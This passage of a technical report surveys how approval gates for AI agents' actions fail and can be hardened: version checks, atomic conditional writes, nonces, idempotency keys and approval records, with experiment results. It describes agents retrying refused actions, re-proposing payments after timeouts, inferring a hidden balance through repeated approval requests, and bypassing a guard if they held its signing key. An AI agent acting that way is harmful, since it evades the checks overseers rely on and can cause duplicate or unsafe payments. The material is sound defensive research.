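
Removing the integrity clause alone did not increase unsafe writes, because the test for work already done caught the same cases. Removing both raised unsafe writes to 15.0%. Checking against an outdated policy was exactly as bad as not checking the policy at all, because every hazard that the policy clause should have caught came from a recent policy change.

None of these defects caused a needless refusal, so they are hard to notice in operation. Users complain about refusals, but a missing clause produces no symptom until an unsafe write goes through. ATR has the same weakness. When Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted the only link between a critical fact and the action that depended on it, in 1%, 5% and 10% of trials, the share of unsafe actions released was 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97%. They recommend linking a decision to all the inputs when it isn't clear which ones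 it used. That repairs a missing link between a fact and a known condition, but it can't add a condition that nobody wrote.

The strongest evidence against relying on conditions alone is a test in which Zheng and colleagues left five hazards out of the declared conditions. The condition check missed all five. The version check caught three, because it reacts to any write to the record, whether or not anyone foresaw the hazard.

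The other two got past every rule, including the one that refuses after any change anywhere. That rule refuses whenever a global counter has moved, so these two must not have moved it. *Global Coherence* (2026), a theoretical paper on teams of agents, gives three requirements for version checks to work: each proposal must record everything it depended on, every write must advance a version, and the check and the write must happen as one step. The paper describes the first requirement as the hardest for agents based on language models.

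In the invoice example, a maintenance script could edit the bank details without advancing any version. Or a bank could add V-3 to its own fraud list, which wouldn't advance any version in the company's database. Comparing versions more strictly wouldn't catch either change. The company would have to send the script's writes through code that advances the version, and have the executor check the fraud list before paying.

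A condition of the right kind can still check the wrong record. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents then each transfer 1 credit from different accounts. A version check on the accounts finds no conflict, but together the transfers bring the team's spending to 11. The condition also has to cover the team's shared total.

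In *VirtualSet* (2026), replacing a data source that an approval relied on voids the approval, even if the new source contains identical identifiers and values. An unrelated renaming leaves the approval in force. Voiding the approval after a change of source seems sensible when the source is part of the reason for trusting a fact, since a balance of 900 from the bank is better evidence than the same balance from a spreadsheet that someone uploaded.

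A change can also alter what the action does. *Matoi* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support operation that keeps its name after an update adds a data export. The approval covered the version before the update, and checking conditions on the customer's account would not reveal the difference.

### Choosing a rule for each field

The executor doesn't have to use one rule for everything. A safety condition can include a test for equality, so the invoice's condition could be:

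```
vendor_status == "active"
invoice_status == "unpaid"
balance >= 400
vendor_account_digest == value at approval
```

Now the balance can change without voiding the token as long as it stays above 400, but any edit to the bank details voids it. An equality check suits fields that decide where an action takes effect, since there is rarely a harmless reason to change a payment's destination while it awaits approval. A threshold works better for quantities that go up and down all day.

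A version check on the whole record is still useful as insurance against forgotten fields. Let $a$ be the fraction of approvals that meet a harmless change to the record, and $c$ the cost of approving a call again. Let $m$ be the fraction that meet a hazard the condition misses and the version check catches, and $L$ the loss when that happens. The version check is worth adding if

$$mL > ac$$

With two changes an hour and a five-minute delay, something changes before about 15% of payments go through. If nearly all of these changes are harmless and a new approval costs \$2 of someone's time, the version check costs \$0.30 per payment. If one payment in 10,000 meets a missed hazard and the company then loses the full amount, the check saves an average of \$0.04 on a payment of \$400 and \$4 on a payment of \$40,000, so it pays for itself above \$3,000. These inputs are invented, and the rate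 of missed hazards, $m$, is hard to estimate because nobody has thought of those hazards. Still, the calculation suggests that a company could reasonably use the condition alone for small payments and add the version check for large ones.

### Who supplies the version and who judges the change

An executor that compares versions should use the number recorded by the runtime rather than one written by the model, as the earlier comparison of the two showed. Zheng and colleagues later repeated that comparison with new proposals from six models. Version numbers written by Llama-3.2-3B led to unsafe writes on 31.7% of decisions, and those written by Phi-4-mini on 17.0%. For the other four models, including two with 27 and 31 billion parameters, the rate was at most 1.1%. With the runtime's numbers, it was zero for all six. The condition check avoids this problem because it doesn't use the version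 number.

A language model could also judge which changes should void a token. *CoAgent* (2026) is built on the idea that a model can tell whether another agent's write has ruined its plan. When a conflicting write occurs, the system notifies the affected agent, which reconsiders and repairs its own work. Every tool has an inverse operation, so the system can undo writes that happened in the wrong order. On ten workloads with heavy conflicts, CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one after another and finished 1.4 times as fast. Conventional locking and version checks achieved almost none of that speedup.

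This approach suits code and documents, where nobody could write down a condition for every possible conflict and a bad edit can be undone. It is riskier for payments, which may be impossible to reverse. The approach also depends on telling the model about the change. In the ShiftGuard tests, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B always went ahead, so they acted unsafely in every decision where the change was invalidating, or 41.7% of the total. Instructing them to consider outdated data and concurrent changes made no difference. The same instruction made Phi-4-mini more cautious, lowering its unsafe rate from 34.6% to 30.1% but also its safe completions from 51.9% to 49.3%. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model did no better than the smaller one, since neither was told about the change. CoAgent notifies its models of changes, so these results don't contradict its own.

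### What a refusal should tell the agent

After a refusal, an agent may give up, ask a person, or send the same call again. Resending is often reasonable if a version check caused the refusal, because most of the calls it refuses may have been fine, but it makes no sense if the cause was an invalidating change.

Zheng and colleagues tested how the wording of the refusal affects this choice. They returned 1,839 refused proposals, all involving invalidating changes, to the four models that had written them.

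| What the model received | Proposals retried |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, plus a new reading from a replica | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, plus the authoritative state | 26.6% |
| A precondition has failed | 5.2% |
| The name of the precondition that failed | 1.6% |

The replica often hadn't received the change yet, so a model that reread the replica found nothing wrong. When an update was slow to become visible, models retried 81.9% of the time, compared with 1.9% when the failed precondition was named.

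Most of the reduction in retries came from giving the model the authoritative state and telling it that a precondition had failed. Naming the precondition reduced retries by a further 3.6 percentage points. This made no difference for Phi or Qwen, but it cut retries by 5.0 points for Gemma and 8.8 for Llama. Explicitly stating that a precondition had failed also had a larger effect on Llama than on the others. Showing Llama the authoritative state lowered its retries by only 9.8 points, and adding the explicit statement lowered them by another 73.3.

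A version check can't give this explanation, because it doesn't know which condition failed or whether any did. For the invoice, a useful refusal would be:

```json
{
  "error": "condition_failed",
  "failed": "balance >= 400",
  "retry": "only after a new approval"
}
```

It leaves out the balance, which the agent may have no right to see. The agent could still narrow down the balance by requesting approvals for different amounts and noting which are refused, so the gateway should limit how often the agent can make these requests.

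The models in this test were small enough to run on local hardware, and larger commercial models might respond better to a vague refusal. The infrastructure tasks also followed templates, which may have made the models' behaviour more uniform than it would be in a long, messy incident. The executor should check every retry however the refusal is worded, so the wording mainly affects how much time agents waste and how many new approvals they request.

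### Reserving the balance

For some facts, the company can prevent a change that would void the token. When the manager starts considering the invoice, the accounting system could set aside 400 of the 900 balance. Other payments could then draw only on the remaining 500, so the condition on the balance would still hold when the approval arrived.

Peng and Wu tested this in MasuGate, their system for enforcing policies that depend on shared budgets and stock. Some transfers waited one second for approval while competing transfers tried to use the same budget. Every pending approval became invalid when the system only rechecked the budget after approval, because competing transfers had used it first, but none did when the system reserved the money. The test was designed so that a competing transfer always arrived, and the agents were scripts rather than language models.

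Reservations slowed other work under heavy load. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait, compared with 18.0% when the system only rechecked. With eight teams or fewer, all of them finished either way. A reservation also blocks competing requests that might have been more urgent, and it ties up money until the manager answers.

A reservation works for quantities such as money, seats or stock, because the system can set some aside. The company can't reserve the vendor's good standing, and it wouldn't want a pending payment to stop a colleague from suspending V-3 for fraud. The executor therefore still has to check V-3's current status and refuse the payment if the vendor has been suspended.

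## Why the final check and the action must be one step

An executor can check V-3's status immediately before paying and still pay a suspended vendor, because a colleague may suspend V-3 between the check and the payment. Better cryptography doesn't prevent this, since a signature only covers the state the validator had read when it signed.

### A valid token describes the past

The argument has three premises:

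1. A valid signature shows that the validator signed the token's contents and that nobody has altered them since.
2. Those contents describe the invoice record as the validator read it at noon.
3. The record can change after noon without any change to the token.

A valid token therefore provides no information about the record at 12:04. Whether the balance is still 900 by then or has dropped to 300, the token's bytes and the validator's public key are the same, so verifying the signature gives the same result and can't detect a change in the balance. Checking the token's expiry can't detect one either, because it only compares the expiry time with the current time.

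Comparing the state hash with a new reading helps, but it doesn't close the commit gap. The record can still change between the last reading and the payment, however many times the executor reads it.

Practitioners have run into the same problem. In *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*, a thread on the forum of the workflow system Temporal, one reply advises against making re-validation a separate step because that "just moves the TOCTOU window". It also warns about a Temporal feature that records a result and reuses it when the workflow runs again. If a workflow stores the answer "authorized" this way and then waits hours for a manager, it will resume with the old answer.

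### Fifty milliseconds

Here is how a payment can go wrong after a correct check:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The executor reads the record, and the state hash matches |
| 20 ms | A colleague blocks vendor V-3 |
| 50 ms | The executor writes the payment |

The company has now paid a blocked vendor, although the signature was valid and the hash comparison was correct. A second reading at 40 milliseconds would have caught this block, but it would have missed a block placed at 45 milliseconds.

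With two changes an hour at random times, the chance that one falls in the 50 milliseconds between the check and the payment is about one in 36,000. A company that makes 1,000 payments a day would see such a change about once every 36 days. That may be tolerable for small payments, but changes don't always arrive at random. Suppose a manager approves a batch containing two payments of 600 from an account that holds 900. Two executors start at the same moment, both read 900, and both pay. The approval triggered both payments at once, so the formula for random changes badly underestimates the risk.

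### One conditional write

The executor can close the gap by leaving the last check to the database. A conditional write is a write that the storage system performs only if a stated condition holds at that instant. For the invoice, with all the fields in one record, it could be:

```sql
UPDATE invoice_records
SET    balance = balance - 400,
       invoice_status = 'paid'
WHERE  invoice = 'INV-17'
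  AND  vendor = 'V-3'
  AND  vendor_status = 'active'
  AND  invoice_status = 'unpaid'
  AND  balance >= 400;
```

The database tests the conditions and changes the row as a single operation. If another program is changing the same row, the statement waits and then tests the new values. If vendor V-3 is blocked at 20 milliseconds, a payment at 50 milliseconds is therefore stopped. A block at 51 milliseconds comes too late to stop the payment, but the vendor was still active when the payment took effect.

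The database returns the number of rows it changed. One row means it recorded the payment, and zero means a condition failed or the record doesn't exist. The database doesn't treat zero rows as an error, so an executor that ignores the count could report a payment that never happened.

The executor's own code should supply this statement and fill in the invoice, vendor and amount from the verified payload. If any change to the record should void the approval, the code can replace the last three conditions with `AND version = 17`, where 17 is the version number from the token.

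The idea comes from optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson set out in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981). A transaction is a group of reads and writes that takes effect completely or not at all. It first reads what it needs and prepares its changes without locking anything. The database then validates the transaction by checking whether others have written to the data it read. If they have, the transaction starts over. In the simplest version, only one transaction at a time can run the code that validates and writes, so no other transaction can change the data between those two steps.

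The method is called optimistic because it assumes that conflicts are rare enough for starting over to take less work overall than locking. That assumption is less reliable for agents. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* puts the time between an agent's read and its write at seconds to minutes, and starting over may require another model call or another approval.

### How much a separate check misses

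Zheng and colleagues included a separate check in their ShiftGuard tests. The software read the record, tested the safety condition in the application, and then wrote unconditionally. In the controlled races, where they forced each change to occur between the check and the write, 45.5% of 3,520 trials ended in unsafe writes, the same rate as with no check at all. Five of the eleven test conditions (45.5%) involved an invalidating change, so the separate check appears to have missed every such change.

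When the competing writers ran freely, the same check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, or about one in a batch of 400. In one busy configuration, 66.0% of attempts were unsafe with no check, and the separate check reduced that to zero. A late check therefore works very well against changes that arrive by chance, but it doesn't protect against someone who can time a change to land between the check and the write.

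The 0.2% figure also depends on how short the gap was. The database ran locally, and the check and write together typically took 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds. An executor that takes 50 milliseconds leaves a gap well over 100 times as long.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a design in which permissions sit in a different system from the data. The software asked an authorization service for permission and then made a conditional write, which protects only the facts it tests. This write tested everything except the permission. The design made unsafe writes in 9.1% of the controlled trials and at most 0.5% of attempts under free-running load. One of the eleven conditions was a withdrawn permission, and 9.1% is about one eleventh, so the design apparently failed whenever someone withdrew a permission between the check and the write.

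### Conditional requests to other systems

An executor often changes a system over the web, where it can't write its own SQL. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, specified an equivalent called a conditional request, which includes a precondition for the server to test before it acts. Its purpose for writes is to prevent lost updates, where one client overwrites another's change without knowing about it. A newer standard has replaced their text and keeps the mechanism. If the server's ETag for the invoice is its version number, the request could begin:

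```
PUT /invoices/INV-17
If-Match: "17"
```

The server compares the tag with the invoice's current one. If they differ, it returns error 412 and leaves the invoice unchanged. An API handbook from NHS Wales also requires servers to return error 428 when a client omits the header containing the tag. This is a sensible rule for agents, because even one caller that omits the header can overwrite other callers' changes.

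Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a similar check. According to the technical blog support.tools, each object has a `resourceVersion` that changes with every modification, and an update that contains an outdated version fails with a conflict error.

These checks close the gap only if the server performs the comparison and the write as one step. A server that compares the tags in its application code and then writes unconditionally has the same flaw as Zheng and colleagues' separate check. Some servers may not compare the tags at all. Strauss (2025) asked on the HTTP working group's mailing list whether a server that doesn't recognize `If-Match` may ignore it. Developers should test for this by checking that the server refuses a request with an outdated tag.

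If the server refuses an approved action because the resource has changed, the agent should request a new approval. The usual advice, given on the reference site http.dev, is for the client to fetch the resource again, reapply its change and resubmit with the new tag. That suits a person editing a document, but an executor that did the same would be using an approval for, say, version 17 to change version 18, which nobody has checked. The executor should therefore always send the version from the token.

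Like any version check, a tag comparison can refuse an action because of a harmless change. Jurkovikj's *Semantic Validators for HTTP*, a draft that is not yet a standard, proposes a second kind of tag that stands for a state the server defines rather than for one representation of it. A server could perhaps use such a tag for the projected fields alone, so opening the invoice wouldn't void the approval.

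### Conditions in several tables

If vendors and accounts are in separate tables, it is tempting to cover both in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE accounts
SET    balance = balance - 400
WHERE  account = 'main'
  AND  balance >= 400
  AND  EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM vendors
               WHERE vendor = 'V-3' AND status = 'active');
```

A single SQL statement that checks the vendor and makes the payment can still leave a gap between the two. At PostgreSQL's default isolation level, the vendor check may use the data as it stood when the statement began. If the statement then has to wait because another payment is changing the same account, and a colleague suspends vendor V-3 during the wait, the payment to V-3 can still go through.

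Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that deletes a stored file if nothing refers to it any more. They ran 100 trials for each combination of check and timing. The table shows how many deletions were unsafe:

| Check before deleting | Reference already there | Reference added during the deletion | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| File's own row only | 100 | 100 | 2.10 ms |
| File's row and the reference table, in one statement | 0 | 100 | 2.11 ms |
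| Lock the file's row, then check both | 0 | 0 | 2.31 ms |

The lock works because the program that adds references also takes it. If that program takes the lock first, the deletion has to wait. The deletion then checks for references in a new statement, which sees everything saved by that point. A program that added references without taking the lock would bring the problem back. The deletion can't lock the reference itself because the reference doesn't exist yet.

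For the invoice, the executor can lock V-3's row in the vendor table before checking it. Suspending V-3 requires changing that row, so anyone trying to do so has to wait until the payment is finished.

A serializable transaction is an alternative to explicit locks. The database lets these transactions overlap, but cancels one when it can't guarantee a result they could have produced by running one at a time. In the controlled races, serializable transactions led to no unsafe writes and safely completed 74.4% of operations, the same share as the conditional write. They had to start over in every trial where another program changed the row, and their median time was 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the conditional write. Serializable transactions should also prevent the unsafe deletions if every program involved uses them, although Zheng and colleagues tested only the lock for that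 case.

Row locks took 0.52 milliseconds and had the highest rate of safe completion, 89.8%. Much of that advantage comes from making the competing program wait for the lock, so that its change arrives after the agent's action and can no longer invalidate it.

Locks also make it possible to use a state hash safely. A database can't turn a SHA-256 digest back into fields to compare, but the executor can do the comparison inside a transaction:

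1. It locks the rows that contain the projected fields.
2. It reads the fields, builds the canonical line, hashes it and compares the result with `state_hash`.
3. If they match, it writes the payment and commits, which releases the locks. Otherwise it cancels the transaction.

The locks stop anyone from changing those rows between the comparison and the payment. They also block every other payment from the account, so the executor shouldn't take them until the manager's approval has arrived.

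Holding locks while an agent works can also increase the amount of text the model processes. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a lock-based design raised it to as much as 1.6 times the original amount on GPT-4o and 2.3 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking for conflicts at the end added about 8% on one workload and no detectable amount on the others.

### Version checks and reservations in agent software

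Zhang and colleagues added a version check to the kind of approval queue in which an old file change had overwritten a newer one, so that each approval included the version of the file it applied to. In 300 constructed test cases, the modified software refused all 160 approvals for files that had since changed and carried out all 140 that were current or had been approved again. Without the check, it carried out all 300 and overwrote newer work 160 times. The check also prevented overwrites in all seven recordings of earlier agent runs to which a competing write had been added.

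In the 160 refused cases, the file had already changed by the time the software compared versions, so this test doesn't cover a change that happens between the comparison and the write. Zhang and colleagues say that the check protects against such a change only if the check and the write are a single atomic step, which no other operation can interrupt. They add that some operations need more than a correct state at one instant. A long read, for instance, needs the data to stay valid until it finishes.

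*PACE* specifies a fuller protocol for systems spread over several machines. In one atomic step, its verifier confirms that the state and policy versions are current, reserves the system for this call, records the decision and issues a token. The token contains a MAC over both versions and the hashes of the proposed call and of the changes the executor must make to it. The executor then acquires a lease (a lock that normally has a time limit) on each resource the call uses. It checks the versions again, marks the token as used, and keeps the leases until it has finished with the resources.

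The whole system has only one reservation, so two calls can't race each other, but they also can't run in parallel. The protocol also relies on every relevant change going through the system or advancing the state version, and a maintenance script might do neither. If the system can neither take a fixed snapshot of a resource nor track its version, it refuses the call.

To handle crashes, the protocol also has the executor save a record to disk before it sends anything. If that record is missing after a crash, the call was never sent. If the record exists but there is no reply, the outcome is unknown, and the system has to read the resource again before relying on it.

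None of this has experimental support yet, because *PACE* evaluated a simpler prototype. The prototype runs in a single process, rechecks its own version numbers before a call and cancels the call if they have changed. Its results against prompt injection therefore don't show how well the reservation and leases work.

### A wallet that can undo a bad trade

Blockchains are an unusually clear example because a program running on one can carry out an action, check the result and undo everything if the result is wrong. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) uses this to protect AI agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. When the agent proposes a transaction, a guard simulates it and checks the simulated result against a policy. The guard then works out conditions for the real result, such as a minimum increase in the wallet's balance, and signs the transaction together with those conditions.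 The wallet, itself a program on the blockchain, records its balances, runs the transaction and reverts it if any condition fails.

The signed call works much like an execution token whose conditions the target enforces. The action and the check belong to one blockchain transaction, so nothing else can run between them. But the agent must not hold the signing key, or it could bypass the guard.

Ghosh tested 50 scenarios in which an attacker changes something after the simulation. In one type, the owner of a cryptocurrency token raises its transfer fee to between 30% and 90%. A guard that only simulated the transaction missed all 50 attacks. With the conditions in place, no attacker gained anything. The wallet reverted 40 of the transactions, and the other 10 went through normally because the attacker found no profitable move within the limits.

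Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so these numbers don't predict how the guard would perform against real attackers. The limits also allow the wallet to receive up to 1% less than the simulation predicted, and Ghosh notes that a well-informed attacker could take roughly that much.

Ten of the reverted transactions show how easy it is to check the wrong result. In these, the agent paid someone in a token whose fee had just gone up. The wallet's balance fell by the expected amount, so a check on that balance passed, but the recipient got only 10% to 70% of the money. The wallet reverted these payments because it also checked how much the recipient received. When Ghosh removed that check, all ten attacks succeeded.

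Ghosh also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, review transactions with and without the simulation results. In one attack, a trading program looked legitimate during the simulation, and its owner then replaced its code. The model approved two of five such transactions when given only the proposed calls. It approved all five when also given the simulation results, which were accurate but described the state before the code was replaced.

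The extra checks added about 46% to the median transaction fee. Ghosh puts the extra cost at about $0.10 to $3.08 per transaction, depending on the network's fee rate. An attacker can still deliberately cause reverts, which wastes the agent's fees and prevents it from finishing its task.

### When the target accepts no condition

The SQL statement for INV-17 changes only the company's own books. The money moves when the bank acts, and the bank doesn't know whether the company has suspended V-3. Even if the bank accepts conditions, it can test them only against its own data.

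*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* gives a travel example. An agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June in the shared trip record. The airline has no access to that record, so it accepts the booking for 14 June. Email is worse, because most mail systems will deliver a correctly addressed message regardless of what has changed, and nobody can reliably recall it.

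**Staging** delays the outside action and keeps it under the company's control for longer. The executor checks the conditions, updates the books and writes the payment instruction to a table called an outbox, all in one database transaction. A separate program then sends the instruction. *Semantic transactions*, a technology newsletter article, describes an agent runtime called Cordon that stages outside effects this way until the agent's whole task has passed validation.

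An outbox also lets the company cancel an instruction cleanly. Before sending instruction 81, the program claims it:

```sql
UPDATE outbox
SET    status = 'sending'
WHERE  id = 81 AND status = 'pending';
```

The code that suspends a vendor runs a similar statement that changes `pending` to `cancelled`. Only one of the two statements can succeed, so if the suspension comes first, the instruction never goes out. A gap remains between the claim and the bank's action.

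If the other system supports holds, the action can be split in two. A hotel can reserve an amount on a guest's card, then collect it days later or release it. An agent can likewise place a hold, check the company's records again, and then confirm. The confirmation still comes slightly after the check, but a mistake made before the confirmation is easy to reverse.

**Compensation** means making up for one action with another, such as requesting a refund or cancelling the flight. Developers often organize this as a saga, a sequence of steps in which the early ones have matching reversals. *Semantic transactions* explains that such a sequence can contain a pivot, a step that the system can't reverse. If something fails before the pivot, the system undoes the completed steps in reverse order. After the pivot, it can only go forward, retrying the remaining steps until they succeed. For the invoice,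 the bank transfer would be the pivot, so the agent should make it only after every other step that might fail has succeeded.

A reversal restores the business position but not the original state. A refunded payment leaves two entries on the bank statement, and an airline may charge a fee for a cancelled flight. The Temporal thread similarly distinguishes stopping safely from rolling back. Refusing to continue after drift prevents further damage, but it doesn't recall a notification that an earlier step sent.

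The remaining risk depends on the length of the last gap and on who might exploit it. Suppose the bank acts 200 milliseconds after the claim, the facts behind a payment change twice an hour, and one change in fifty makes the payment invalid. The chance of a bad payment is then about one in 450,000. For payments of 400 dollars, the expected loss is less than a tenth of a cent each, which hardly justifies more engineering. If a vendor can time a change to fall within the gap, a limit on the size of payments would help, as would a delay during which someone can still cancel.

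### When a signature is worth having

If one application receives the agent's call, applies the policy and owns the invoice record, a conditional write is enough. The application can run the SQL statement as soon as the call arrives. If a manager has to approve the payment first, the application can store the call, as ASU does, and run the stored copy with the same conditions. Signing the approval would add little, because the agent never holds the approval.

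A signature becomes useful when the approval leaves the validator's control. The agent may carry it to the executor, or it may pass through a queue that other programs can write to. The validator and the executor may also belong to different teams or companies, with no shared database where the executor could look up the approved call. In Zheng and colleagues' test with a separate authorization service, the conditional write could not check the permission. For such cases, they suggest validating a decision token as part of the write.

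That token should also identify the version of the permission, and the write should compare it with the current version. Otherwise the signature would still be valid after someone withdrew the permission, and the write could still go through. The Temporal thread similarly recommends creating a short-lived credential in the same step that performs the action and passing the original snapshot to the target as a precondition.

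The executor can check the signature, the audience and the payload hash before the write, because these checks concern bytes that stay the same once it has its own copy. This lets it reject forged or altered calls without locking anything. The checks on the vendor's status, the invoice's status and the balance belong inside the write, because these can change at any time. The record of accepted nonces also belongs there, because two copies of the same token can arrive at the same moment.

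## Single use, retries and revocation

If the executor records the nonce in the same database transaction as the payment, nobody can use one token twice. The company can still pay INV-17 twice, because "once" can mean three different things:

- The executor accepts each token at most once.
- The company spends each approval at most once, however many tokens the validator issues for it.
- The effect happens at most once, so the vendor receives a single payment of 400.

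Suppose the company's books show the invoice as unpaid until the bank confirms the transfer. At 12:04 the executor accepts the token and the bank pays V-3, but the bank's reply is lost. The agent sees a timeout and proposes the payment again. The record still shows an unpaid invoice and a balance of 900, and the manager's approval is on file, so the validator issues a second token with a new nonce. The executor accepts that token too, and the vendor receives a total of 800 on a single approval, even though each token was used only once.

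A payment can also go through twice when the company uses the approval only once. If the executor sends the instruction and gets no reply for ten seconds, its networking software may automatically resend it. The bank may then treat the two messages as separate payments.

Marking the invoice as paid before contacting the bank would prevent the second token. But many actions have no such field to check, so a second email or a second top-up of a prepaid account looks just like a legitimate new request.

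| Property | What a system must remember | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Token accepted once | Nonces already used | Executor |
| Approval spent once | Each approval and how much of it remains | Store shared by validator and executor |
| Effect happens once | Requests already carried out, with their results | The bank |

### Why single use needs memory

An executor that has only the token, the public key and a clock can't enforce single use. If it accepts a token at 12:04:00, it will accept the same bytes a second later, because the signature is still valid and the token hasn't expired. It has to record the nonce, and if there are several executors, they have to share that record, or each could accept the token once. A token can avoid the need for a shared record by naming one machine in `aud`, but then no other machine can take over if that one fails.

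The store also has to handle simultaneous requests. If two executors look up the nonce and then write it, both may find it missing before either has written it. A single statement avoids this, provided the database requires every `jti` in the table to be unique:

```sql
INSERT INTO used_nonces (jti, keep_until)
VALUES ('0b9d6c52-7e1f-4c38-9a54-2f6e8d10b7a3',
        '2026-10-07T12:08:00Z')
ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;
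```

One inserted row means the executor may continue, and zero means someone has already used the token. In PostgreSQL, a second insert of the same nonce waits for the first transaction to finish. If that transaction rolls back, the nonce becomes available again, which is fine as long as nothing has happened outside the database.

The store can delete a nonce once no executor would accept its token. The invoice token expires at 12:05, but an executor that allows three minutes for clock differences would accept it until 12:08, so the store has to keep the nonce until then.

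*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* describes a verifier that accepts a payment permission for a fixed period after issue, and a store that forgets each nonce after the same period, counted from first use. The researchers suggest tolerating clock differences of about five seconds. If the verifier accepts permissions up to five seconds late but the store doesn't keep nonces any longer, someone could replay a permission in those last five seconds.

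The paper also underestimates storage. At 10,000 requests per second, the store peaked at about 12 MB, and lengthening the period beyond ten seconds did not increase that peak. But each test lasted only ten seconds, so the store never held more than about 100,000 nonces. At the same size per nonce, a 60-second period under sustained load would need about 72 MB, which is still small.

Replay checks usually get perfect scores in tests, because they either find the nonce or don't. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor that checks records before they reach a model and limits which files a token can affect. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed and unsigned records. Leong describes this as a test of whether the code works, not of how well it resists an adaptive attacker. In a separate test, a program with a valid token caused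 deletions within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials. Replay checks can't prevent these deletions, because the token is genuine and new.

### A crash between the nonce and the result

The bank isn't part of the company's database transaction, so the executor has to either contact the bank first or record the nonce first. If it contacts the bank first and crashes before recording the nonce, the token still works and the company may pay again. If it records the nonce first and crashes before contacting the bank, the payment isn't made. For payments, recording the nonce first is safer, because a missing payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate.

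After a restart, the executor may find a used nonce with no result. The nonce doesn't indicate whether the bank paid, refused, or never received the instruction. If the bank has already paid, requesting a new token and retrying could make the company pay twice.

An idempotency key lets the executor retry safely. It is an identifier that stays the same across retries, so the bank can recognize a repeated request and return the earlier result instead of paying again:

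1. The executor saves the key, the exact request and the nonce before it contacts the bank.
2. It sends the request with the key.
3. The bank records the key and makes the payment in one atomic step.
4. If no reply arrives, the executor sends the same request with the same key.
5. The bank returns the stored result, or makes the payment if it never received the first request.

The bank should refuse a request that reuses a key with a different amount or payee. It also has to store keys for longer than the executor keeps retrying. If it deletes them after 24 hours, a later retry can make a second payment.

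The idempotency key should come from the approval rather than the token. If the executor used `jti` as the key, a retry with a fresh token would have a new key, and the bank would treat it as a new payment.

An idempotency key prevents duplicates but does not protect against drift. If the bank never received the 12:04 request, a retry at 12:30 is the first payment, and a colleague may have suspended V-3 since then. The executor should check V-3's status again before retrying. If V-3 is now suspended, the executor should ask the bank what happened to the original request instead of sending it again. If the bank supports neither keys nor lookups, the executor should mark the result as unknown and leave it to a person. Until that person resolves it, the validator should refuse new tokens for the invoice.

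### A durable record of each approval

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call it "semantic replay" when a system uses an approval more often than the user allowed, even if every token is new. Their system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each approval, which they identify as

$$\alpha = (\sigma, e_u, b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the action (the user, the operation, its full arguments and the resource it affects), $e_u$ is the user's confirmation, and $b$ is the number of times the system may carry out the action, which is 1 for the invoice. Since $\alpha$ includes neither the token's identifier nor the agent's session, restarting the agent doesn't create a new approval.

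The database allows only one record for each pair of $\sigma$ and $e_u$. When the agent asks again after a timeout, CapLease returns the existing record instead of creating another. Each permitted use then moves through three states:

1. **Issued:** the approval is available.
2. **Prepared:** an executor has claimed it in one atomic step. The record now contains the idempotency key $k = H(\nu \,\|\, j \,\|\, \mathrm{tool})$, where $\nu$ identifies the record and $j$ the permitted use.
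3. **Committed:** the tool has returned a receipt with the same key.

If the executor crashes after the second step, it resumes with the prepared record and the same key. If the agent delegates the task, the second agent draws on the same budget.

Xu and colleagues list seven failures, of which tracking used tokens prevents only the first:

| Failure | With the invoice | What CapLease relies on |
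|---|---|---|
| Old token replayed | The agent presents the used token again | The approval is no longer in the issued state |
| Fresh token issued | The agent gets a new token after a timeout | One record per action and confirmation |
| Simultaneous issue | Two requests try to create two records | The same rule, enforced by the database |
| Simultaneous use | Two executors both see an unused approval | The atomic move to prepared |
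| Use by someone else | Another executor presents the approval | The record names the executor |
| Confirmation replayed | One click by the manager supports two approvals | The confirmation covers one action and budget |
| Crash duplication | The executor restarts and pays again | The idempotency key |

To see how often agents repeat themselves, Xu and colleagues ran three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent call again:

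| What the agent encountered | Runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

This is the most informative result in the paper because it measures how models behave rather than whether the paper's software follows its own rules. It shows that timeouts alone can cause repeated requests, without an attacker. It doesn't mean that 39.8% of real payments would be duplicated, since every run included an uncertain outcome.

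A system that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated proposals, while CapLease issued none. SUDP, an earlier design with single-use grants, never accepted the same grant twice in 282 test workflows, but in all of them it issued a new grant for an approval that had already been used. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard also allowed every reissue. They were designed to check whether an action is allowed, not to count how often it happens.

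The researchers then killed and restarted processes in 12,000 tests covering twelve failure points. Duplicate effects occurred only when the receiving tool didn't recognize idempotency keys, although CapLease still limited how many uses it admitted. Issuing, claiming and committing an approval took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

CapLease also has to recognize when two calls are equivalent. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9% in 324 pairs, and it never mistook two different actions for the same one in another 324 pairs. When it misses a match, it treats the call as a new action that needs a new confirmation, which a busy manager might grant.

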